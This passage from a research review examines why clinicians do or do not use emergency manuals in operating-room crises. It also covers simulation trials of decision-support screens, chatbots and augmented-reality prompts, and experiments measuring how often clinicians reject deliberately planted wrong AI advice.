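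Simulation training is the best-supported remedy, although most of the evidence is correlational. Stanford residents rated manikin simulations and studying the manual on their own as the most influential preparation. The equipment need not be expensive. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Macrae describe brief, low-technology exercises in the operating room that made staff more familiar with the manual and more willing to use it, though willingness does not necessarily lead to use. In the Chinese survey, 67% of respondents who explained why they had not attended simulation training said that nobody had organized any. Huang and colleagues report that about 40% of participants in a two-hour course for instructors had arranged training at their own hospitals within two months.

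Clinicians may lack time to use a manual for two reasons. Some crises end before anyone could consult one, as in ten of the 32 cases of non-use in the interview study, and training cannot change that. Others last long enough, but everyone is busy with other tasks. In the Chinese survey, 56% of respondents said events happen too quickly and 49% said there were too few staff to help. Stanford's residents gave the same two reasons. Huang and colleagues add that a clinician who does not know the manual may find it slow to use and blame the pace of the operating room.

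Waiting for help or a stable moment before opening the manual, as the Stanford Anesthesia Cognitive Aid Program advises, eases the conflict. Some clinicians evidently do wait. In 30% of the Chicago events in which clinicians consulted an aid, they did so after the first critical steps. The reader experiments suggest that having someone free to read would help when clinicians' hands are full, but none of the roll-outs measured this. In Chicago, clinicians cited "no time" slightly more often after the roll-out than before.

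Pride is harder to measure because few people give it as a reason. Sanchez and Huang, in *Successful Evidence-Based International Emergency Manual Implementation Strategy*, list resistance from clinicians who prefer to rely on their own skill and experience. In the survey on free manuals, 35% of respondents agreed that doctors must remember the protocols themselves. The largest Chicago category, "not needed", might hide the same attitude, but it could also be accurate, since it was the most common reason given in cases of low oxygen and low blood pressure, which anesthesiologists treat often.

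Still, a team's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has finished the list. People who have forgotten a step feel the same as people who have completed them all. In the interview study, teams completed every key action in only four of the 22 cases where they had time to use the manual but didn't. The Chicago lecture told staff how thinking deteriorates under time pressure, and "not needed" barely changed, from 60 to 57. Explaining the problem in general terms may not be enough, because clinicians can accept it and still make an exception for themselves. In France and Canada, more than 70% of respondents said they had forgotten familiar steps in a crisis, so many already know it happens to them. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Macrae recommend local data and stories from colleagues. These are plausible remedies, but nobody has tested them against a lecture.

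When roles are unclear, a manual stays shut if each person assumes that opening it is someone else's job. In Chicago, "another person was running the crisis" was the most common reason for not using the manual in cardiac arrests, where many people respond and one takes charge. The person in charge is the least free to read, and the rest may wait to be asked. Mentions of this reason fell from 25 to 13 after the roll-out, although the department had not assigned a reader and expected the anesthesia team leader to direct others from the card. In simulation sessions where respondents had used aids, 45% of Canadian respondents but only 24% of French respondents said the team had given one member the job of reading aloud.

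The last barrier is workplace culture. Only 12% of Chinese respondents said their colleagues might not approve of their using a manual, but a junior doctor who fears disapproval has a strong reason not to use one. Stanford's residents reported that support for using aids had grown since the manual arrived. The manual may have caused this, or residents who liked it may have noticed the support more. Blanié and colleagues cite research linking failed roll-outs to large operating suites, weak institutional commitment, too little training time, and the absence of a champion, a respected colleague who promotes and uses the manual. At the ABC Medical Center, 12% of respondents had learned of the manual from residents, who had used aids in simulation since early in their training, so junior staff can evidently influence senior staff too.

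### Create, familiarize, use, integrate

Removing one barrier tends to expose another, so a roll-out has to address several together. In *Implementing emergency manuals*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Howard (2013) proposed a four-element model, which Goldhaber-Fiebert and Macrae later described in more detail.

A hospital usually creates its manual by adapting an existing one, adding its own telephone numbers, drug names and doses, and procedure for massive bleeding. This gives staff a sense of ownership, but each change can introduce a typing error or make the page too crowded to read. Airlines control this risk by starting from the manufacturer's checklist, which a national regulator has approved, and leaving local changes to specialist staff. Few hospitals have comparable staff.

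The hospital familiarizes staff with the manual by teaching them why it exists, when to open it and how to find a page. Clinical use requires a copy wherever an emergency might occur, someone who will suggest opening it, and a reader if enough people are present. The hospital integrates the manual by making its use an expected part of managing a crisis, with support from leaders, champions in each profession, and discussion of real cases. The elements overlap and need not come in order. For example, the story of a crisis in which the manual helped can persuade others to train, and a crisis in which it was hard to follow can lead to a better page.

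The model helps explain the Chicago result. The department created cards, put them in every machine and familiarized people with them through lectures, but it had little time to integrate them, and its training apparently included no practice in simulation. A second large academic practice got further. It formed a team to choose a manual, work out the logistics and educate staff, then introduced a customized Stanford manual in January 2015. Six months later, researchers described three crises to 60 members of the anesthesia staff in their normal workplace and gave them 60 seconds to say what they would do. Only 41.7% opened the manual. Clebone and colleagues cite this 2019 study as further evidence that an organized roll-out does not ensure use.

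Staff who opened the manual named a median of 21 of 30 critical steps, compared with 18 for those who did not. Before the roll-out, the median for all staff was 16, so even those who left the manual shut did slightly better. They may have learned something from the roll-out, or they may have been a more capable group, since the researchers did not assign anyone to use the manual. If they did learn from it, counting how often people open a manual during crises misses part of the manual's value.

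No study has compared a hospital that addressed all four elements with one that addressed only some, so the model remains a well-informed checklist for planners. The evidence that hospitals need to do more than distribute a manual is much stronger than the evidence for any particular additional step.

### What clinicians' reports can show about patients

Nearly all of this research relies on clinicians' accounts of their own work. Clinicians are the best source on why they didn't open a manual, and they can describe specific events that an outsider would never see. An anesthesiologist who says that the gas stayed on until someone read out the instruction to turn it off is reporting an action and when it happened, which is better evidence than a general opinion that the manual helped.

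General opinions of manuals are favorable almost everywhere, so they are a poor guide to how well manuals work. Over 80% of respondents to the Chinese survey said manuals improve confidence, organization and cooperation, although 45% had never used one in a crisis. In *Use of an emergency manual during an intraoperative cardiac arrest*, every clinician interviewed said the manual helped the team function. The researchers chose the case as a positive example, to learn how things go well, so the study could not show how often that happens.

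Self-reports are least reliable for detecting harm. Nobody in the interview study said the manual had impeded care, but clinicians can report only harm they noticed. A team that followed the wrong page might remember that its response was orderly and the patient did badly, without connecting the outcome to the manual. All the interviewees worked at hospitals that had invested in manuals, which may have made them reluctant to criticize them.

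These studies cannot show whether manuals save lives. An interviewee cannot know what would have happened to the same patient without the manual, and patients whose teams opened it differ from those whose teams did not. For instance, a longer crisis gives a team more time to fetch the manual and may also be more dangerous, so a simple comparison of deaths could make the manual look harmful even if it helped. Unlike the simulation trials, the field studies do provide evidence that clinicians sometimes use manuals with real patients and catch omissions by doing so.

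### A Swedish study that has apparently not reported

Dryver and colleagues designed a study in the emergency department at Lund, Sweden, to depend less on memory. Under their protocol, teams would first manage the patient and settle on a plan. The recording nurse would then ask which checklist to display on a large screen, read out each item, and record whether the team had already done it, considered it inappropriate, or would now do it because of the checklist. The software would log which pages the team opened, and a nurse who logged in but didn't use the manual would select a reason for not using it.

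Three emergency specialists would then review 50 cases in which the checklist had prompted at least one action. They would judge whether each action was indicated, neutral or not indicated, without knowing whether it was taken before or after the checklist was used. Their review would detect unnecessary tests and treatments, a possible harm that interviews can easily miss.

The standard for success was low, however. The investigators regarded the manual as worthwhile if at least 10% of the prompted actions were indicated, and planned the sample assuming that the true figure was 21% or more. The manual could therefore pass even if most of the actions it prompted were useless or harmful. The study also had no randomized comparison and was too small to detect an effect on deaths.

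The investigators planned to run the study from September 2023 to March 2024, but no results appear to have been published, and it is unclear whether the study took place. Syfrah (2022), a website that republishes trial records, gives its status as unknown, while ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Checklists Resuscitation Emergency Department* still lists it in 2026 as not yet enrolling. The investigators last updated the record in December 2022, nine months before the planned start, so neither entry shows what happened afterward.

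## Simulations of clinical teams working with computer decision support

An emergency manual mostly leaves the diagnosis to the team, so it offers limited protection against fixation. A decision support system can help with the diagnosis, but it also gives the team one more thing to look at and discuss during a crisis. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) filmed anesthesia teams managing simulated malignant hyperthermia, with and without such a system, to see how it changed the way they worked.

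### The Cassandra screen

The system, Cassandra, is a research prototype from an earlier study. It runs on a touchscreen set into the drape between the surgeons and the anesthesia team. Someone types or speaks a suspected diagnosis, which appears in the center of the screen with the six most likely alternatives below it. The alternatives appear even when the suspected diagnosis is the most likely one, so the team always sees other possibilities.

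Each diagnosis appears as a bar with a row of boxes for its symptoms, the most important on the left. A green box inside the bar means the symptom is present, and a gray box outside it means the symptom is absent. A blue box on the edge marks a symptom the system cannot detect, such as sweating, which the team has to check and enter. One checkmark shows that the system has assessed a symptom, and two show that the team has confirmed it. Once the team settles on a diagnosis, it can open treatment steps taken from existing checklists.

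In the experiment, a researcher in the next room, rather than software, followed the state of the manikin and updated the boxes by hand, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The teams therefore worked with a system that presumably never misread the monitors, whereas a real one sometimes would.

Each of the 14 teams had one anesthesiologist and one anesthesia nurse from a large German teaching hospital. The researchers randomly assigned seven teams to use Cassandra and covered the screen for the other seven. Every team took over an anesthetized patient during a keyhole appendix operation. Two minutes later, the patient's heart rate rose and oxygen level fell. The patient then worsened until the team ordered dantrolene, which ended the scenario.

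### Time to diagnosis, workload and blood tests

Teams with the screen ordered dantrolene an average of 545 seconds after the patient began to deteriorate, compared with 519 seconds for teams without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. (The reported p-value of 0.41 appears to be one-sided. A two-sided test gives about 0.84, which does not change the conclusion.)

Wolf and colleagues treat the similar times as a sign that the system is efficient, but with seven teams in each group the study could have missed a large effect. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about four minutes faster with the screen to five minutes slower. Times also varied less among the teams with the screen, though this difference was not significant either (p = 0.069).

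Afterward, each participant rated their workload on a standard questionnaire that covers effort, frustration and four other kinds of demand. Nurses' average rating was 7.7 with the screen and 10.7 without it (p = 0.029), mainly because they reported less effort and frustration. Anesthesiologists' average rating was 9.9 with the screen and 11.5 without it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.17). The screen may also have helped anesthesiologists, since their ratings were lower with it too and the groups were very small.

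All seven teams with the screen ordered an arterial blood gas, a test that measures blood acidity, among other things. Some teams without the screen never ordered one and concluded that the patient had malignant hyperthermia when exhaled carbon dioxide rose alarmingly, although such a rise often has another cause. The screen had some boxes that teams could fill in only from the test result, and these boxes probably reminded them to order the test.

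### Nurses took a larger part in the diagnosis

In the teams without the screen, some nurses talked a lot with the anesthesiologist, but others gave an opinion only when asked. In one recording, the anesthesiologist read out the blood results, worked toward a diagnosis and asked the nurse to confirm it, but the nurse never answered.

Nurses who had the screen often operated it. In one team, the anesthesiologist was preparing an infusion, so the nurse typed in "malignant hyperthermia", read the first symptoms aloud and confirmed the fast heart rate. The anesthesiologist and nurse then went through the remaining symptoms together.

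This looks like a gain because the nurse could follow the anesthesiologist's reasoning, catch a mistake in it and prepare for what came next. A screen that both can see may also make it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, just as reading a manual aloud may help a medical student do so.

*Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, is consistent with that. It observed 45 intensive care teams of four working with a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient. In the better-performing teams, people were more likely than chance to suggest a new diagnosis or voice a doubt just after consulting the ventilator's data. For example, one person disputed a colleague's diagnosis by pointing out that the ventilator showed very shallow breaths. New suggestions were less likely than chance after someone asked a colleague for information. However, the study was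 observational, so it cannot show that consulting the ventilator made any team perform better.

The screen can also make a poor argument more convincing. Late in one of the German scenarios, an anesthesiologist was still considering whether to investigate sepsis. The nurse counted aloud the green boxes for malignant hyperthermia and pointed out that the other diagnoses had fewer, and the anesthesiologist agreed to commit to malignant hyperthermia. The nurse was right about the diagnosis, but a count of matching symptoms is crude evidence when most of those symptoms have more common causes. In a patient with sepsis, a similar count might have persuaded the anesthesiologist to drop a justified doubt.

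### Checking became more uniform, and early treatment slower

Most teams with the screen checked the symptoms thoroughly and in the order displayed, so their work looked similar. The other teams differed widely in what they checked and how much of their thinking they said aloud.

Uniform checking is useful when it ensures that every team orders an important test, but here it seems to have delayed treatment. Teams without the screen often formed a tentative diagnosis early and quickly turned off the anesthetic gas, while teams with the screen waited to be sure of the diagnosis first.

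The delay in stopping the gas matters because the gas triggers the reaction. A team can stop it on suspicion alone, since another drug will keep the patient asleep. The researchers noticed the delay in the videos but did not report its length. They timed only the order for dantrolene, so two teams with identical times could have left the patient exposed to the gas for very different periods.

Wolf and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have preferred to do nothing rather than risk doing harm, or the screen may have kept their attention on the diagnosis. They support the second explanation with an earlier simulation, in which a resuscitation aid kept the leader focused on life support when it was time to look for the cause of the arrest. In both cases, the team seems to have concentrated on whatever the display covered. Wolf and colleagues suggest listing symptoms alongside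 actions that can help and do no harm, such as stopping the gas, which seems sensible, but they have not tested it.

### Calls to the senior physician came later

At this hospital, one senior physician supervises two or three operating rooms and can be reached by telephone. Teams without the screen often called the senior physician early, while most teams with it consulted the screen first and called only once they had a diagnosis. Teams with the screen also asked the surgeons fewer questions, and some spoke of the system as "her" or "the aunt".

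The early calls contributed little to the diagnosis, so calling later did little harm. In five of six teams without the screen, the anesthesiologist had decided before calling and used the conversation to justify the decision. One anesthesiologist named malignant hyperthermia at the outset, listed some of the symptoms that supported it, and let the senior physician speak only after running out of things to say. Because the senior physician heard the conclusion first, most of these calls were of little use as second opinions.

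Delay in calling for help matters more when the team needs more people. Teams with the screen called later and used the call to ask for staff to prepare drugs. Dantrolene takes several people to mix, and they arrive later if nobody calls until the diagnosis is settled. An AI assistant could display a reminder to call as soon as someone enters a life-threatening diagnosis, which would keep the benefit of the screen without delaying help.

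Consulting the surgeons less is also risky, because they may know of a harmless explanation for the rising carbon dioxide, such as the gas they pump into the abdomen.

### The first guess was right

According to Wolf and colleagues, every team using the screen had suspected malignant hyperthermia for some time before committing to it, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing six alternatives on a screen would help a team that started with the wrong diagnosis to correct it. An anesthesiologist who entered "bronchospasm" might notice that another bar had more green boxes, or spend several minutes confirming the symptoms of bronchospasm.

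The researchers saw no sign of premature closure or confirmation bias in the teams with the screen, and they describe those teams' diagnoses as more reliable. Those teams did check more, but all 14 teams reached the correct diagnosis, so the extra checking made no difference to accuracy in this case. Also, a team that looks for support for its diagnosis will appear unbiased if the diagnosis is correct.

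The study also covered only one hospital and one scenario, and each team used the system once, when it was still a novelty. The study did not separate the effect of the software from the effect of the display. A printed sheet with the same diagnoses and symptoms might have engaged the nurses just as well, at far lower cost. A third group of teams with such a sheet would have tested this.

### Trauma students with a chatbot

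A chatbot on a laptop is much harder for a team to share. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) reports a pilot trial with 41 final-year students in Finland. The students already belonged to eight teams, and the researchers randomly gave four of them access to the free version of ChatGPT-4o mini. Nobody taught these four teams how to use it, and all of them chose to write their questions in Finnish. Each team worked through 18 trauma tasks, using manikins and simple models.

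The chatbot improved neither speed nor accuracy. Average response times were similar (p = 0.88), apparently because students read the chatbot's answers instead of talking, so consulting it added little time. Every team in both groups answered 14 of the tasks correctly, and the groups differed on the other four.

| Task | Teams correct without the chatbot | Teams correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
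| List the contents of each compartment of the lower leg | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Describe how surgeons fix a broken shinbone with a nail | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Identify and rank the complications of that operation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Say when a patient with a chest drain needs the chest opened | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Overall, teams without the chatbot answered 67 of 72 tasks correctly (93%), and teams with it answered 60 correctly (83%). The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

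On every task, the four teams with the chatbot were either all right or all wrong, as one would expect if they took their answers from the same source. Such uniformity can do harm, because teams that trust the same system can all make the same mistake, which independent teams rarely do. However, Gustafsson and colleagues did not record the questions or the chatbot's replies, so nobody can check whether it supplied the three wrong answers.

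The facilitators rated teamwork from 1 to 5. All four teams without the chatbot scored 5, while those with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5 (p = 0.08). The facilitators noted that students turned to the laptop, read in silence and often accepted the output without discussing or checking it. The scores are weak evidence by themselves, because the scale rewarded talking and the facilitators could see which teams had the laptop. But the behavior the facilitators describe is a serious concern, because a colleague can correct a mistake only if someone says it aloud, and students are unlikely to know enough to spot every error alone.

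Confidence in managing trauma rose in both groups, but more in the teams without the chatbot (p = 0.02). Four weeks later, scores on a short quiz were similar, at 89% without the chatbot and 84% with it.

ChatGPT-4o mini was a small model, and using it in Finnish probably made its answers worse. A newer model would very likely make fewer mistakes, but it would not necessarily get students talking again. A team might also check its answers even less if those answers were usually right.

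### Experts with a chatbot

Experienced clinicians had different complaints. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026), twelve specialists in childhood diabetes each led a team through simulated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They had access to a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had equipped with current guidelines and a calculator.

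On a scale from −3 to +3, the specialists rated the chatbot +1.4 for novelty, but −1.2 for efficiency, −1.1 for dependability and −1.05 for clarity. They said its long replies forced them to pick out the useful parts and check them when they had the least time. It could repeat the guidelines correctly, but someone on the team had to keep typing in accurate, timed data. It also could not determine whether a surprising potassium result came from a damaged blood sample.

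Monzani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot increased mental load. The specialists' comments support this, but the study had no comparison group without the chatbot, and the paper reports no direct measurement of mental load or of how well the teams treated the patient. All twelve specialists had also worked on Italy's guidelines for this condition. Few clinicians would need help less, so a general pediatrician at a small hospital might find the same chatbot much more useful. That pediatrician would still have to type in the patient's data unless the system received it directly from the monitors and the laboratory.

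### Prompts for each member of the team

Another way to avoid distracting the whole team is to give each member only the information they need. Two hospitals, in Calgary and Geneva, tested a system called InterFACE-AR with 18 teams managing a simulated cardiac arrest in a child. The system follows fixed rules and does not use an LLM. A nurse records events on a tablet, and the software uses the entries to choose the next prompts. The leader's headset shows timers, next steps and reversible causes, while a second headset shows drug doses to the nurse preparing them. A large wall screen shows everyone the overall plan. Nine teams used the system, and the other nine had the usual pocket card.

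Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork* that leaders using the system rated their workload 15 points lower on a 100-point scale, and the nurses keeping the record rated theirs about 14 points lower. The nurses preparing drugs rated theirs about 13 points lower, but this difference could be due to chance. Teamwork scores were slightly higher with the system (39.2 out of 54, compared with 35.8), while leadership scores did not differ significantly.

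The effect on treatment was narrower. *Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* (Siebert, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in the time to the first dose of epinephrine (97 seconds with the system and 114 with the card). Later doses were more regular with the system, and only 2 of 19 intervals between doses fell outside the recommended three to five minutes, compared with 9 of 21 with the card. The system's four-minute timer probably explains most of this difference, and a hospital could provide a timer without headsets.

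These teams did better than the Finnish students, but the participants, tasks and software all differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about displays. Four of the nine leaders with InterFACE-AR taught pediatric resuscitation, compared with one of the nine with the card, which may have helped the InterFACE-AR teams. The researchers told every team the cause of the arrest after six and a half minutes, so the trial did not test whether the system helps with diagnosis.

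Speech is another way to reach people whose eyes and hands are busy. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) tested a supply cart, secretly controlled by a person, that directed teams to the right drawer during simulated pediatric emergencies. Participants reported less effort when the cart spoke the drawer number than when it flashed a light or did neither. However, only 45 of 115 participants completed the workload survey, and the overall test across all workload measures was not significant.

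*Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study by the same group, in which participants preferred speech for finding supplies and lights for medication reminders. Fewer than half of the participants had a clinical background. In the first study, when someone asked for an item that was not in the cart, the team got no answer because the design gave the operator no button to announce this.

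None of these experiments tested whether a team would reject a wrong prompt, and the usual teamwork scales would not measure this. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, point out that researchers designed those scales, including the one used with InterFACE-AR, to rate how people work with one another. A team could score highly for clear communication while giving the wrong treatment.

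## Experiments in which clinicians receive correct and incorrect AI advice

To test whether clinicians can reject wrong advice from a machine, researchers usually plant errors in advice that is otherwise good. Nearly all the participants worked alone, so the results describe individual judgment without colleagues who might have objected.

### A recommendation at the end of a trauma report

The experiment closest to a real emergency concerned badly injured children. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, recruited 35 clinicians from surgery, emergency medicine and critical care in six US hospital systems. Each watched 12 videos based on real cases and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure. Over about 90 seconds, a voice reported the ambulance crew's findings and then the examination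 findings. The clinician had another 30 seconds to answer. The researchers picked cases in which at least one of the two decisions was borderline.

Each clinician handled three cases without support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation on each decision after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could control its errors, and made 9 of its 12 recommendations correct. They told the clinicians that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

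The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with information alone as with no support, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two displays did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.15), so the experiment does not establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

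The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. In about half of the decisions, clinicians answered before they had heard any examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. When clinicians settled on an answer before seeing the recommendation, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for answers given at the same stage with the information-only display, even though the two displays were identical up to that point. The 64% is slightly inflated because it leaves out people who corrected a mistake after seeing the recommendation, and some of the gap is probably chance.

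Clinicians who did see a recommendation seldom gave up an answer they had already chosen. They corrected a wrong answer in 15 of the 66 decisions where a correct recommendation followed it, and abandoned a right answer in 2 of the 31 where a wrong recommendation followed it. They changed their answers more often when the advice was correct, although the numbers are small. Of those who saw a wrong recommendation before answering, six then answered correctly and six did not. Mastrianni and colleagues found no overall effect of whether the recommendation was correct (p = 0.47), but only 102 decisions were assigned a wrong one, so the study could have missed real harm.

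Neither display slowed the clinicians. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a disagreement even when the AI was wrong, because it made the physician stop and think. A senior surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting". Some who ignored the advice thought it lacked nuance, or distrusted it because they did not know how the developers had trained the system. Others worried that overriding it would cause distrust within the team or get them into legal trouble, and a surgical resident expected juniors to be more afraid of contradicting it.

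They worried less about the organized information, which one resident called "pretty objective". That description may be too generous, because a display that highlights some findings draws attention away from others and from tests nobody has done yet. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the display should also show what information is missing.

### Catching unsafe advice

Physicians with more time caught most of the dangerous AI recommendations in an intensive care simulation at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive care physicians to assess six simulated patients with sepsis. The physicians prescribed hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a fictional AI system's advice and could revise their doses. The advice was safe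 for four patients and unsafe for two, for whom it recommended an extreme overdose or underdose.

The researchers also asked whether the physicians would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through, but they asked for a senior opinion on roughly half of those, so they stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe recommendations in total.

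Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked, although the equipment worked for only 19 of the 38. Their gaze settled on the AI screen about 960 times when the advice was unsafe and 700 times when it was safe. They did not look significantly more often at the clinical evidence (the patient's chart, the monitor or the manikin) when the advice was unsafe.

This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. They had just examined the patient and committed to a dose, so they may not have needed to look twice at a very different one. The habit would matter more if the advice were plausible and only a detail in the chart showed it was wrong.

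The AI screen also displayed four kinds of explanation, such as the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. In theory, a physician could use an explanation to discover why the advice was wrong. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, each explanation drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to show whether this difference was real. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

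Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. The overall rate rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Asking for a second opinion is a useful safeguard if someone senior is free to answer. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. The attempts rarely worked, but two junior physicians who had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation agreed to let it go ahead.

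### Junior anesthesiologists who decided first

Junior anesthesiologists did much worse at catching errors, even though they too had committed to a plan before seeing the advice. Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Bridging the experience gap*, randomly assigned 32 of them at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, to work alone or with DeepSeek-R1, an LLM trained to reason through a problem before answering. All 32 answered 20 written cases, five about crises. Those with the model wrote a plan for each case, read the model's answer, then revised the plan as they saw fit. Sixteen senior anesthesiologists answered the same cases without the model.

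| Score out of 100 | Juniors alone | Juniors with the model | Seniors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62 | 86 | 92 |
| Completeness | 54 | 84 | 91 |
| Safety | 71 | 90 | 94 |
| Crisis cases, overall | 62 | 84 | 89 |

Juniors did much better with the model than alone, and the remaining gaps between them and seniors were not statistically significant. With 16 people in each group, this does not show that juniors with the model performed as well as seniors.

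In five of the cases, the researchers had inserted an error into the model's answer. Juniors caught 22 of the 80 errors they encountered (28%): 11 of 32 dosage errors, 9 of 32 omissions of a serious contraindication, and 2 of 16 errors about how quickly a drug acts and wears off. Yang and colleagues report that seniors caught 73 of 80, but they also say that the seniors answered independently, and they do not explain how the seniors saw the faulty advice.

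The average scores can be high despite this poor detection, because good advice in 15 cases can outweigh bad advice in five. The comparison also uses only the final plans, so it does not show how often a junior replaced a sound plan with a dangerous one.

The size of the errors explains at most part of why the London physicians did so much better. One planted dosage error, for example, confused micrograms with milligrams, which changes a dose a thousandfold. Experience probably mattered too, since about half of the London physicians had worked in intensive care for at least five years. They also had to say, for every patient, whether they would stop the recommendation. That question encourages suspicion, and an assistant in an operating room might not ask it.

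The juniors may also have hurried through the three-step procedure. Those with the model took 33.3 minutes over the 20 cases, compared with 33.8 minutes for those without it. This is about 100 seconds per case to write a plan, ask the model, read its answer and revise. Yang and colleagues take the similar times as a sign that the model caused no delay, but the juniors may also have put little effort into their first plan, which matters because a first decision protects against bad advice only if the person has thought about it.

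Yang and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet suitable for guiding care in emergencies during surgery. They would limit the models to less urgent uses, such as planning complex cases and training residents.

### Whether wrong advice is worse than none

Training people to distrust the model is an obvious remedy for automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them, chosen at random, could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

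Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the average loss includes some who may never have read the errors.

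Physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, could use their ordinary reference sources, and had no patient to treat at the same time, unlike clinicians in an emergency. Even so, ample time and a course did not fully protect them from the influence of incorrect AI advice.

An important limitation of the trial is that no group worked without AI. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of flawed advice. For example, a physician who would miss a diagnosis with or without flawed advice is not harmed by it, but still scores lower than one who received the right answer.

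The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. A system that is nearly always right gives users far more than ten correct suggestions in a row, so better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

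### Information, recommendations and options

An assistant that only organizes information gives the clinician no answer to copy, which should limit automation bias. The trauma clinicians worried least about this option. But it also does not challenge a clinician who has already settled on the wrong answer, and it produced no clear improvement in the trauma experiment.

An AI can offer a list of options instead of a single recommendation, so that the clinician still has to choose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians. The study used six complicated sepsis cases and a real model that had done well on sepsis patients overall but less well on complicated ones. Physicians saw either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up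 to three options to avoid. Each also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice | Best treatment chosen | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | — |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did not perform significantly better or worse with any format than without aid, but those who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. The single-recommendation group also did far better than the recommendations alone.

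They managed this largely by adjusting poor advice. The researchers had arranged the treatments on a grid by amount of fluid and strength of blood-pressure drugs. When the recommended treatment was a poor choice, physicians tended to choose one next to it on the grid, and neighboring treatments were much more often optimal than those farther away. Seven participants, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Several physicians who instead saw options to consider disliked getting conflicting suggestions that the model rated about equally.

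Physicians can correct bad advice by adjusting it only when it is close to the right treatment. They can change a recommended fluid dose by one step, but they can't get from a mistaken diagnosis of bronchospasm to a blocked breathing tube by a small adjustment. The result is therefore more encouraging for advice about doses than for proposed diagnoses, where fixation begins.

### Who should answer first

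Asking clinicians to decide before they see an AI's advice should keep it from shaping their judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians in a study by DBMI researchers deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. However, deferring helps when the advice is correct.

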